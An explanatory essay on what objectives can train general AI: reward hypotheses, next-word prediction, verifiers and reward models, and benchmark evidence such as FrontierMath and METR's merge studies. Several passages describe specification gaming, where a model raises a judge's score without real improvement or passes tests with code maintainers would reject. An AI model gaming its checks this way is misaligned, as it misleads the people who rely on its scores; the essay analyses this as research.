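They cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, as evidence. In Go, its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all three together because each helps to win the game.

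Neither Clune nor Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind want to reward intelligence itself. Silver and his colleagues say little about which environment to use because they expect some form of intelligence to emerge in any sufficiently rich one. Clune thinks the environment is the hard part. He observes that no amount of practice at Go will produce a system that can drive or write poetry, so AlphaZero's success does not show that developers can supply an environment that requires every ability a general intelligence needs.

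The maze also shows that a reward can favour the right behaviour without the learner ever finding it. The robot with the highest possible score is the one that reaches the exit, so the reward was "enough" in the sense that the best behaviour was the desired behaviour, but 37 of the 40 runs never found it. A pebble collector could have the same trouble. It would gather a few more pebbles each day by getting quicker with its hands, while founding a quarrying company would leave it with fewer pebbles for years before it had more. Silver and colleagues hypothesise about what maximising a reward would require, and separately conjecture that powerful learning systems would in practice learn to do what is required. They give no guarantee of how much experience that would take, and accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

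### Whether one number can express a goal

Silver and colleagues assume that a reward is a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that an intelligent agent has to balance several aims, and that one number cannot always represent the balance. The usual way to combine aims is to give each a weight and add them up, which can make some compromises impossible to choose.

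A driverless taxi might have three driving styles, each rated out of 10 for safety and for speed. The cautious style gets 10 and 0, the fast style gets 0 and 10, and the balanced style gets 4 and 4. If each style's total is a weighted sum of its two ratings, with weights that add up to 1, the balanced style always totals 4 and one of the extremes totals at least 5. So no choice of weights selects the balanced style, although many passengers would prefer it.

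A programmer could get round this by making the reward equal to the lower of the two ratings, which is still a single number. Strictly ranked aims are harder. If any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed, and safety can vary continuously, no single number reproduces that ranking. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that sees only the total reward has no basis for adjusting when priorities change, whereas one that sees the parts separately can learn about all of them in advance. *Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post, gives the example of a bird learning to sing. Rewarding the bird for singing well helps it learn the song, but also affects its decision about how long to practise and how long to look for food.

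These objections weaken the claim about goals more than the claim about intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, learn and imitate, and that it can produce language, though not everything people do with language. An agent trained on a crude total of several goals might become very capable while making trade-offs that nobody wanted.

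Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They start from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. Since outcomes are often uncertain, the ranking also has to cover gambles, which give each of several histories some probability. They prove that a reward can reproduce the ranking if, and only if, the ranking meets five conditions:

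1. **Completeness.** For any two gambles, it puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing the same alternative into two gambles does not change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
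4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor, γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

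where r(t) is the reward for the step. If a step has a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, it turns continuations worth 10 and 4 into histories worth 10 and 4.6. The difference has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, which is 0.9 times as much.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. The trustees of the literacy charity do not have a complete ranking because they have never settled their priorities. Putting safety strictly above speed violates continuity, because no risk of an accident is small enough for a faster journey to make up for it. An instruction to alternate between two actions breaks the fifth condition, because the value of the second step then depends on the first. The usual fix is to include a record of the earlier choice in the information that determines the reward.

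The theorem removes one possible reason for believing the objective claim, that rewards might be too simple to express a complicated purpose. Bowling and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that builds the reward from any ranking that meets the conditions. But the algorithm needs the ranking first, and nobody has one for general intelligence. To provide it, somebody would have to be able to say which of any two long records of behaviour they preferred. The theorem also leaves open whether a system could learn from the reward, which was the difficulty in the maze.

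### Next-word prediction as a counterexample

While researchers debated rewards, developers found an objective that produces broad abilities without referring to any of them. Averaged over a whole text, the penalty used in pretraining is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The text has N words, wᵢ is the word in position i, and p is the probability that the model gave to that word after seeing all the words before it. (Real models work with pieces of words.)

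If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, the same as for a blind guess among four equally likely words. Raising the probability to 0.5, as in a guess between two words, lowers the penalty to 0.69. Anything that helps the model rule out half of the remaining candidates therefore lowers the penalty by another 0.69.

Many different abilities help a model rule out candidates for the next word. Consider the sentence "The train left at 3.40 and took fifty minutes, so it arrived at 4.30." A model that can predict only that the sentence ends with a time of day might spread its probability evenly over fifty plausible times, giving the right one 2%, for a penalty of 3.91. A model that can add might give it 90%, for a penalty of 0.11. Elsewhere in the training text, the next word depends on French grammar, on what a character in a story believes,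 or on how a computer program behaves. The objective doesn't specify any of these abilities, but the model gets better at them because each one lowers the penalty somewhere. Silver and colleagues make the same argument about the squirrel, but here the rich environment is a very large body of human writing.

Next-word prediction avoids each of the problems that Clune foresaw. It requires no definition of intelligence. It is not flat, because even a model that knows nothing can lower its penalty by learning that "the" is a common word. It could have been misleading, since a model might have kept making small gains from grammar and common phrases without ever learning to add, but the small gains led to larger abilities. Developers learned this by training models, and an engineer can find a good objective this way without first proving that it will work or being able to say why it does.

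The claim that nobody knows what to train a general intelligence to do is therefore false in its strongest form, because people know of an objective that produces much of what they mean by general ability. The example also supports part of Clune's case, because developers got broad ability by training for an objective other than intelligence.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because nobody has shown that further improvement in predicting text would close the gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues found, or enable a model to do most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, so the finished systems do not show what prediction achieves alone. In addition, the prediction objective gives no extra weight to the words that matter most. If learning to reason raises a model's probability for the one word that settles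 a difficult argument from 1% to 99%, the total penalty falls by 4.6. Raising the probability of each of 10,000 commas from 80% to 80.1% lowers it by 12.5. As a model improves, the abilities it still lacks may account for very little of the remaining penalty, which would leave training with only a weak signal for acquiring them.

### Sutton's objection that prediction is not a goal

Sutton rejects the counterexample. He argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting text is not a goal about the world. A squirrel's behaviour affects how hungry it is, but a model's predictions during pretraining don't affect which word comes next, because the text is already written.

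In a related argument in 2021, he and his co-authors wrote that prediction can help a system understand its experience but cannot be enough by itself, because it gives the system no principle for choosing what to do. They added that a system trained to imitate people may never go beyond what people already do. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

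Patel (2025) replied about a week later on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argued that imitation is itself reinforcement learning, with episodes that last a single token (a piece of text). The model acts by choosing a token, and its reward depends on whether that token matches the text. Imitation can be described this way mathematically, but the description leaves out Sutton's concern that an agent must deal with the consequences of its actions, because a one-token episode has no later steps for an action to affect.

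In chess, for example, a model that learns from the games of mediocre players lowers its penalty by predicting their mistakes. If it finds a better move and gives that move a high probability, its penalty goes up. A reward for winning would favour the better move even if nobody in the records had ever played it. Sutton is right that training a system only to predict does not reward it for succeeding at anything in the world.

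A system trained on prediction may still be able to learn to succeed. Patel argues that imitation can help models learn better from the actual results of their actions, and results from recent systems support this. GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on both prediction and rewards, scored far higher than earlier models on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player has to work out the aim and then act on it. The result doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed, so Sutton could fairly say that the rewards made the difference. But it is evidence against the view that starting from text cannot lead to progress. A model that has already read about keys, doors and scoring systems can reach a first success far sooner than one that starts with random moves, so it has a reward to learn from when the other model would still have none.

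Although Patel expects language models to reach AGI first, he thinks the systems those models go on to build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Learning from experience could also provide new data, so their disagreement bears on data as well as objectives.

### Systems that make their own objectives

The writers discussed so far assume that a developer chooses the objective. In *Subjective functions*, the Harvard psychologist Gershman (2025) suggests that this assumption may be the mistake, and that human-like intelligence depends on the ability to make new objectives. Children, for example, invent games, and adults set themselves goals that no one asked for. Gershman asks what rule an agent could use to choose its goals, and calls such a rule a subjective function because it depends on the agent's internal state.

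His formal set-up has two levels. At the lower level the agent already has a goal g, which is some state of its environment, and it pursues g by ordinary reinforcement learning:

- The reward R is 1 when the agent is in state g and 0 otherwise.
- The value V is the total reward the agent can really expect from its present state, given how it behaves. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1.
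- V̂ is the agent's own estimate of V.
- The prediction error at each step is δ = R + γ × V̂(next state) − V̂(present state). It is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected.

At the upper level, the agent acts by choosing its next goal, and its situation is its current goal and internal state. The subjective function is the value the agent tries to maximise at this level.

Gershman wants a function that leads the agent to many different goals, moves on briskly from the ones it has achieved, and reuses calculations the agent already makes. It should not depend much on how a designer describes the environment. It should also resist self-deception, since an agent that can pick its own rewards might simply declare every state delightful. He proposes expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors the agent can expect:

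U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂

The sum is this short because most of the terms cancel. Each step adds the estimate for the next state, and the following step subtracts it, provided the estimates don't change in between.

Suppose an agent is choosing among four goals, and U is a goal's true value minus the agent's estimate of it. The agent has mastered the first goal, which has a value and an estimate of 0.8, so U is 0 and the goal no longer attracts it. The second goal is hopeless, with a value and an estimate of 0, so U is also 0. The third is within reach but the agent underrates it, with a value of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.2, so U is 0.4. The agent overrates the fourth, which has a value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.5, so U is −0.2. The agent picks the third goal. Once it has learned what that goal is worth, U falls to 0 and the agent looks for another.

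Some human behavior fits this pattern. Gershman cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach on a wall or jump for one. Most of those told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play preferred to jump. In a similar test, children told to collect stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. The children may have chosen goals that taught them about their own skill, or they may just have enjoyed jumping. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

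The proposal only partly answers the claim that nobody knows what objective to train for. Gershman points out that the two levels can be rewritten as a single ordinary learning problem with a larger set of states. The agent then has one fixed objective, chosen by a designer, which is to look for goals that will turn out better than expected. Still, that objective doesn't specify a task or require a definition of intelligence. It could also serve as the reward that Clune left unspecified, and it resembles POET's rule of keeping only courses that are neither too easy nor too hard.

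To use the framework, an agent has to predict where its own estimates are too low, with only those estimates to go on. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and that nobody knows how well it would cope with a vast number of possible goals. The maze with missing walls suggests a possible problem, because an agent could leave it and make each of the endless places outside a goal. Expected prediction error should do better there than novelty search, but only if the agent's estimates carried over from one spot to the next. An agent that had learned to walk anywhere would then expect to succeed and lose interest.

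The agent would also have no reason to prefer goals that matter to anyone else. One of Gershman's examples of human goal-setting is Bruce Masters, who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs. An AI system that chose its goals this way might become very capable, but its developers would still have to get it to pursue their goals.

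## Why training depends on checking results automatically

Once developers have chosen a task, reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt at it, and even a small training run can involve tens of thousands of attempts. The checking claim is that AI improves only on work where something can produce those scores cheaply and reliably.

### How a score changes the model

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, in 2024. The model makes several attempts at one problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then weights each answer by how far its reward was above or below the group's average, making above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

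*Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) gives the formula for the weight, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The weight applies to the whole answer, so the model also becomes more likely to repeat any mistaken steps in the two right answers.

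| Answers the verifier passes | Weight of each passed answer | Weight of each failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none failed |

When all the answers to a problem fail, or all pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular difficulty with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help, which is one reason to start with pretraining. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 about 47%.

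The table also shows the effect of a faulty verifier. If two answers are right but the verifier wrongly passes a third, all three get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two right answers, that answer gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. Random mistakes may cancel out over thousands of problems, but if the verifier makes the same mistake every time, the model becomes steadily more likely to write the kind of answer that triggers it.

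*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division by σ, so with two right answers the weights are +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Developers also usually limit how much one update can change the model's probabilities. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a closely related method, sets the limit at 20%. If the model had given a word a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in one update would not improve the training objective any further. Neither leaving out the division nor limiting the update stops training from reinforcing wrong answers that the verifier passes.

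### Wei's law and Yao's second half

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei stated the importance of checking as a general rule. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. A team of engineers might need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

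His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
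5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Meeting the fifth condition would help with the group of eight failures, because a score that separated bad answers from slightly better ones would give the model something to learn from. The literacy charity meets hardly any of the five conditions. Even if its trustees decided on their aims and waited years for results, nobody could run a thousand copies of the charity to compare them, and adults might have learned to read for reasons unrelated to how the trustees ran it.

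As evidence, Wei observes that almost all the popular AI benchmarks of the previous ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI had solved most of these benchmarks. But he also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would have had difficulty becoming popular. The record therefore contains too few hard-to-check tasks to show how much worse AI did on them.

Wei's better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, tests them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can immediately check whether the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. However, AlphaEvolve can work on a single problem, and its solution does not have to work for any other. Its success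 is therefore good evidence for the law but little evidence about general intelligence.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Writing an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and writing thorough tests makes a program easy to check.

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, had argued in *The Second Half*, three months before Wei, that defining problems and evaluating solutions now matter more than inventing training methods. For decades, the methods had been the hard part. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest that was its main test had about 1,300.

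Yao thinks this changed when researchers found a recipe that works on many kinds of task. It combines pretraining, large amounts of data and computing power, and letting the model reason in words before it acts. In 2019, without the full recipe, he trained agents built on GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures. They needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what they learned did not help with the next one. Now, he argues, a researcher's specialised method might improve results on a task by 5%, while the next general model might improve them by 30% without being designed for that task.

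If the recipe can master almost any benchmark, progress depends on choosing better benchmarks. Yao observes that AI has beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on bar exams, yet the economy has hardly changed. He suspects the tests are the reason. They usually run without a human taking part, whereas someone dealing with customers has to keep asking questions. They also treat each task separately, whereas an engineer who fixes one problem in a company's code is better prepared for the next. In his slides, *Language Agents*, Yao contrasts tests of practical work with tests whose rewards are easy to collect.

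Evaluating a model is less demanding than training it, because a laboratory can evaluate a finished model with a few hundred careful human judgements. But a poor test can misdirect training. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers use benchmark scores to decide such things as which data to mix and which version of a model to release. If a test leaves out customers' questions, its scores give developers no reason to prefer a version that handles them better.

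### The checking claim in three premises

Neither Wei nor Yao goes as far as the checking claim. Wei expects AI to be much better at checkable tasks than at others, and Yao includes creative writing among the things his recipe can handle. To conclude that AI improves only where checking is cheap and reliable, one needs three premises:

1. Training needs a verifier.
2. Most valuable work has none.
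3. Ability gained on checkable work does not carry over to the rest.

Pretraining is an exception to the first premise, since nobody has to judge the answers. The premise is more plausible for reinforcement learning, because people could never mark every answer by hand. Each of the main experiments by Yin and colleagues used 61,440 answers, in 60 rounds of 1,024. At five minutes per answer, one person would need 5,120 hours to mark them. Training a small model with automatic scoring took about three hours.

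For tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, such as giving advice or holding a conversation, developers often use a reward model. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score as many new answers as training requires, without needing a correct answer to compare them with.

Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on the same small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, using a program that checked the final answer, and another on chat requests, using a reward model that scored responses without a reference answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the exact checker and to 79.2% with the reward model. The checker's advantage was slightly larger on AIME, a difficult American competition, where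 it led to a score of 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the reward model.

Most of the improvement therefore did not require an exact verifier, even in mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the human preferences it was trained on. If so, reinforcement learning still needs a way to judge results, but that way can be imperfect and learned from people.

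### Attempts to make more work checkable

The second premise is hard to measure. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended, including creative writing, advice and explanations. But this is a share of use, so a quick request for a birthday poem counts as much as a request for a business plan. The premise could also stop being true if developers found ways to check such work.

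One way to check results automatically is to write marking criteria and have a model apply them. For a short story, these might cover the plot, the characters and the originality of the language. Motwani and colleagues first tested whether a model can recognise better writing than it usually produces. They had small language models write several stories from the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared each pick with a story the same small model had written in a single attempt. The picks won more than half the time, and more often when the small model had more stories to choose from. So the small models could provide some useful guidance for their own training.

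But training on a fixed list of criteria soon stopped working. The model's score from the judge climbed almost to the maximum, while its win rate against the original model levelled off early, at roughly 55% to 65%. The model had learned to raise its score without improving its stories further.

Motwani and colleagues then changed both the judging and the criteria. Their judge was a fixed copy of the original model, which compared two stories at a time on one criterion. A story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other stories it beat, so beating five out of seven earned 0.71. Every 100 training steps they added a criterion. The newest one counted for half of the reward, and the older ones shared the other half. With three criteria, a story that beat 5/7 of the others on the newest and 2/7 and 3/7 on the older two would earn

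(1/2 × 5/7) + (1/4 × 2/7) + (1/4 × 3/7) = 0.54

The changing reward gave the model less time to exploit the weaknesses of any one criterion. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human evaluators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved on the original model's score by 14.6% on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health. The human evaluators' preference matters most, because a model judge could share the biases of the model it helped to train. The method still needs a list of criteria, so someone has to know roughly what makes a story or a medical answer good.

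Another approach is to have the judge reason before it decides. *RM-R1* (2025) treats scoring as a reasoning task and sets out the same group-average formula for training. Such a judge could read two answers, write out an argument about which is better, and get a reward of 1 if it chose the one that people had preferred. The judge's choices can then be checked automatically during its own training, but only against people's preferences, so a judge could match those perfectly and still approve a persuasive answer that is wrong.

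In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) use human examples to cover what an exact check leaves out. They train a second model to distinguish the first model's answers from ones that people wrote, and add its output to the ordinary reward. In fixing software bugs, a model trained this way did as well as one trained only on the exact check but made much smaller changes to the code. The smaller changes would matter to a programmer who has to maintain the code, although both versions pass the same tests.

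Formal proof offers much more certainty, but in a narrower field. A mathematician can have a language model write a proof in Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean will reject a false step however convincing it sounds, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Someone who wanted to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but left out the condition that the two numbers be prime, would get a valid proof of something trivial.

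The economist Tom Cunningham expects automatic checking to spread well beyond mathematics and programming. In *LLM verification* (2025), he imagines documents that come with a checklist on which several language models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. Such a checklist would lack Lean's guarantee, because no rule of logic determines whether an essay is readable. It would be only as reliable as the models that filled it in.

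### When checking is harder than producing

All these methods rely on a judge who can recognise a better answer more easily than the model can produce one. Wei himself gives cases where checking is not easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

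Training makes judging even harder, because it reinforces whatever answers the judge accepts. A judge may correctly assess the answers people usually write but fail on unusual ones that a model produces during training. When a model exploits these failures, researchers call it specification gaming.

However, checking does not have to be easy or perfect to be useful. Suppose a judge compares two answers and picks the better one 60% of the time. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0, so without the division by σ their weights are +0.5 and −0.5. On average, the better answer gets

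0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = +0.1

A perfect judge would give the better answer a score of +0.5. If random mistakes lower the average score to +0.1, the model still learns in the right direction, but the average training signal is a fifth as strong. If the judge instead always prefers the longer answer, more training will mainly produce longer answers.

The diet remains a problem even for a laboratory willing to wait, because nobody has a judge that can assess it better than chance before the results come in. The charity's trustees are in a similar position with many of their decisions. The claim that training depends on automatic checking is most convincing for work like this, where even experts can't tell a good decision from a bad one at the time.

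### Whether ability carries over from checkable work

A shortage of verifiers would matter much less if practice at mathematics and programming also made models better at everything else. Ability does carry over from one kind of checkable work to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. It improved on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One of these tests involved building software over several hours, which the training tasks had not required, and the model went from completing one task out of 20 to completing five.

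Studies disagree on how well training in one subject carries over to others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters only on mathematics, rewarding right answers. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. When they trained the same model to imitate a larger model's solutions to the mathematics problems, the average fell to 29.0% or below. The reward therefore seems to have preserved abilities that imitation damaged. But one test accounted for about 60% of the gain, and the score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

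Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less carry-over. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models had gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, but results varied widely. One programming model lost 23 points outside its subject, while a larger model from the same family gained 24.

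To rule out differences in how developers had trained those models, Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. Training on mathematics improved its programming but worsened its performance on questions about law, medicine and finance. Its overall score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. When they repeated the experiment with a different small model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. They emphasise that the difference between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere was about the same in both experiments, but whether a model gets better or worse at other subjects seems to depend partly on the model.

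Neither study directly tests the third premise, because all the questions in both had known answers. Medical exam questions are very different from mathematics, but a program can still mark them. Yin and colleagues come closer to testing the premise, because they also gave their models open-ended requests. Another model compared the replies with those of a reference model, and the scores below show how often each trained model won.

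| Training | Mathematics problems solved | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with an exact checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an exact checker produced 45% as much improvement as chat training on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement may reflect a change in how the model answers more than in its ability. The starting model had only been pretrained and had no practice in answering requests, so any training that taught it to give a complete answer could have raised its score.

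The large gains came from combining a reward model with open-ended requests. Using more checkable questions did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the one trained only on mathematics. Changing only the reward also made little difference (third row).

Because a model judged the replies, Yin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gave much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2, 21.9% for the chat-trained model and 8.9% for the mathematics-trained one, but the order was the same. Chat training also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after they adjusted for the length and formatting of the replies.

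This evidence suggests that ability carries over to work without right answers, but that training on that work directly is much more effective. AI can therefore improve where no exact check exists, if people can supply judgements good enough to learn from. But Yin and colleagues tested only single replies to single requests. People can compare two such replies in minutes, and reward models are trained on these comparisons. Comparing two ways of running a charity for several years would take far longer, so a reward model for that kind of work would be much harder to build.

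## How AI performs when success is clearly defined and when it is not

If AI improved only where success can be checked easily and reliably, the same models should do well on tasks with clear standards and badly on the rest, and the gap should grow. The ideal test would include two versions of each task, one with a clear standard and one left to judgement. Published comparisons fall short of this. The closest apply two standards to the same code, while the loosest compare the same model's results on two tests that have little else in common.

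### Mathematics that a computer can mark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A program can check the answer to each problem, and the hardest problems form Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. A table that the software company Vellum took from the announcement lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

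The scores in that table come from a corrected version of Tier 4. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which may have lowered earlier scores. But the correction cannot explain the 24-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra, because both were tested on the corrected version.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. This does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI found that it had solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5 still reached 87.8%.

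Models have also solved problems that no person had solved. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, a version of Astra supplied the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, the proof-checking program. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. The proofs are therefore about as certain as a proof can be, provided the formal statements match the original problems. But as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success, so the ten proofs show that the model can sometimes solve such problems but not how often.

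In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Only the formally checked results are evidence of what AI can do when success is clear. The others need expert readers, as most research mathematics does. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) makes the same point about ten research problems OpenAI had attempted in February, where correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances. But people picked the problems for the ten August results, and no program can check whether a problem is worth solving.

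### Code that passes its tests and code that people would use

Software offers a closer comparison because people can judge the same code by two standards. Automated tests can check it, and a project's maintainers, the people in charge, can decide whether to merge it into the project.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model could not see the original programmers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's attempts and judged that none was ready to merge.

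Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had faults in formatting or similar details. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the model had saved perhaps two thirds of the work.

Only some of these failures support the claim about checking. Good documentation is hard to define, but programmers have long used automatic tools to catch formatting faults. The model's formatting failed a standard that was easy to check but missing from the tests.

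The sequel, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and more careful. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 problems from real software projects, with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements.

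METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers.

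Both standards apply to the same code, so differences in task length or in the models' training cannot explain the gap. But METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which made merging the stricter standard by design. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

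Time spent on review and repair may also help explain why AI has increased the amount of code more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. But a product also needs somebody to decide what to build and find people who want it, and a company may be slow at both even when all its code is good.

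### When the test is wrong

Automatic tests can also reject code that works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) summarizes the audit's criticisms as poor test design and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems during training. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

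METR found far fewer such errors. In a check of 27 problems, the tests rejected a valid patch for only one. OpenAI had deliberately chosen problems that many models had failed to solve, where faulty tests are most likely, so the two results may be compatible.

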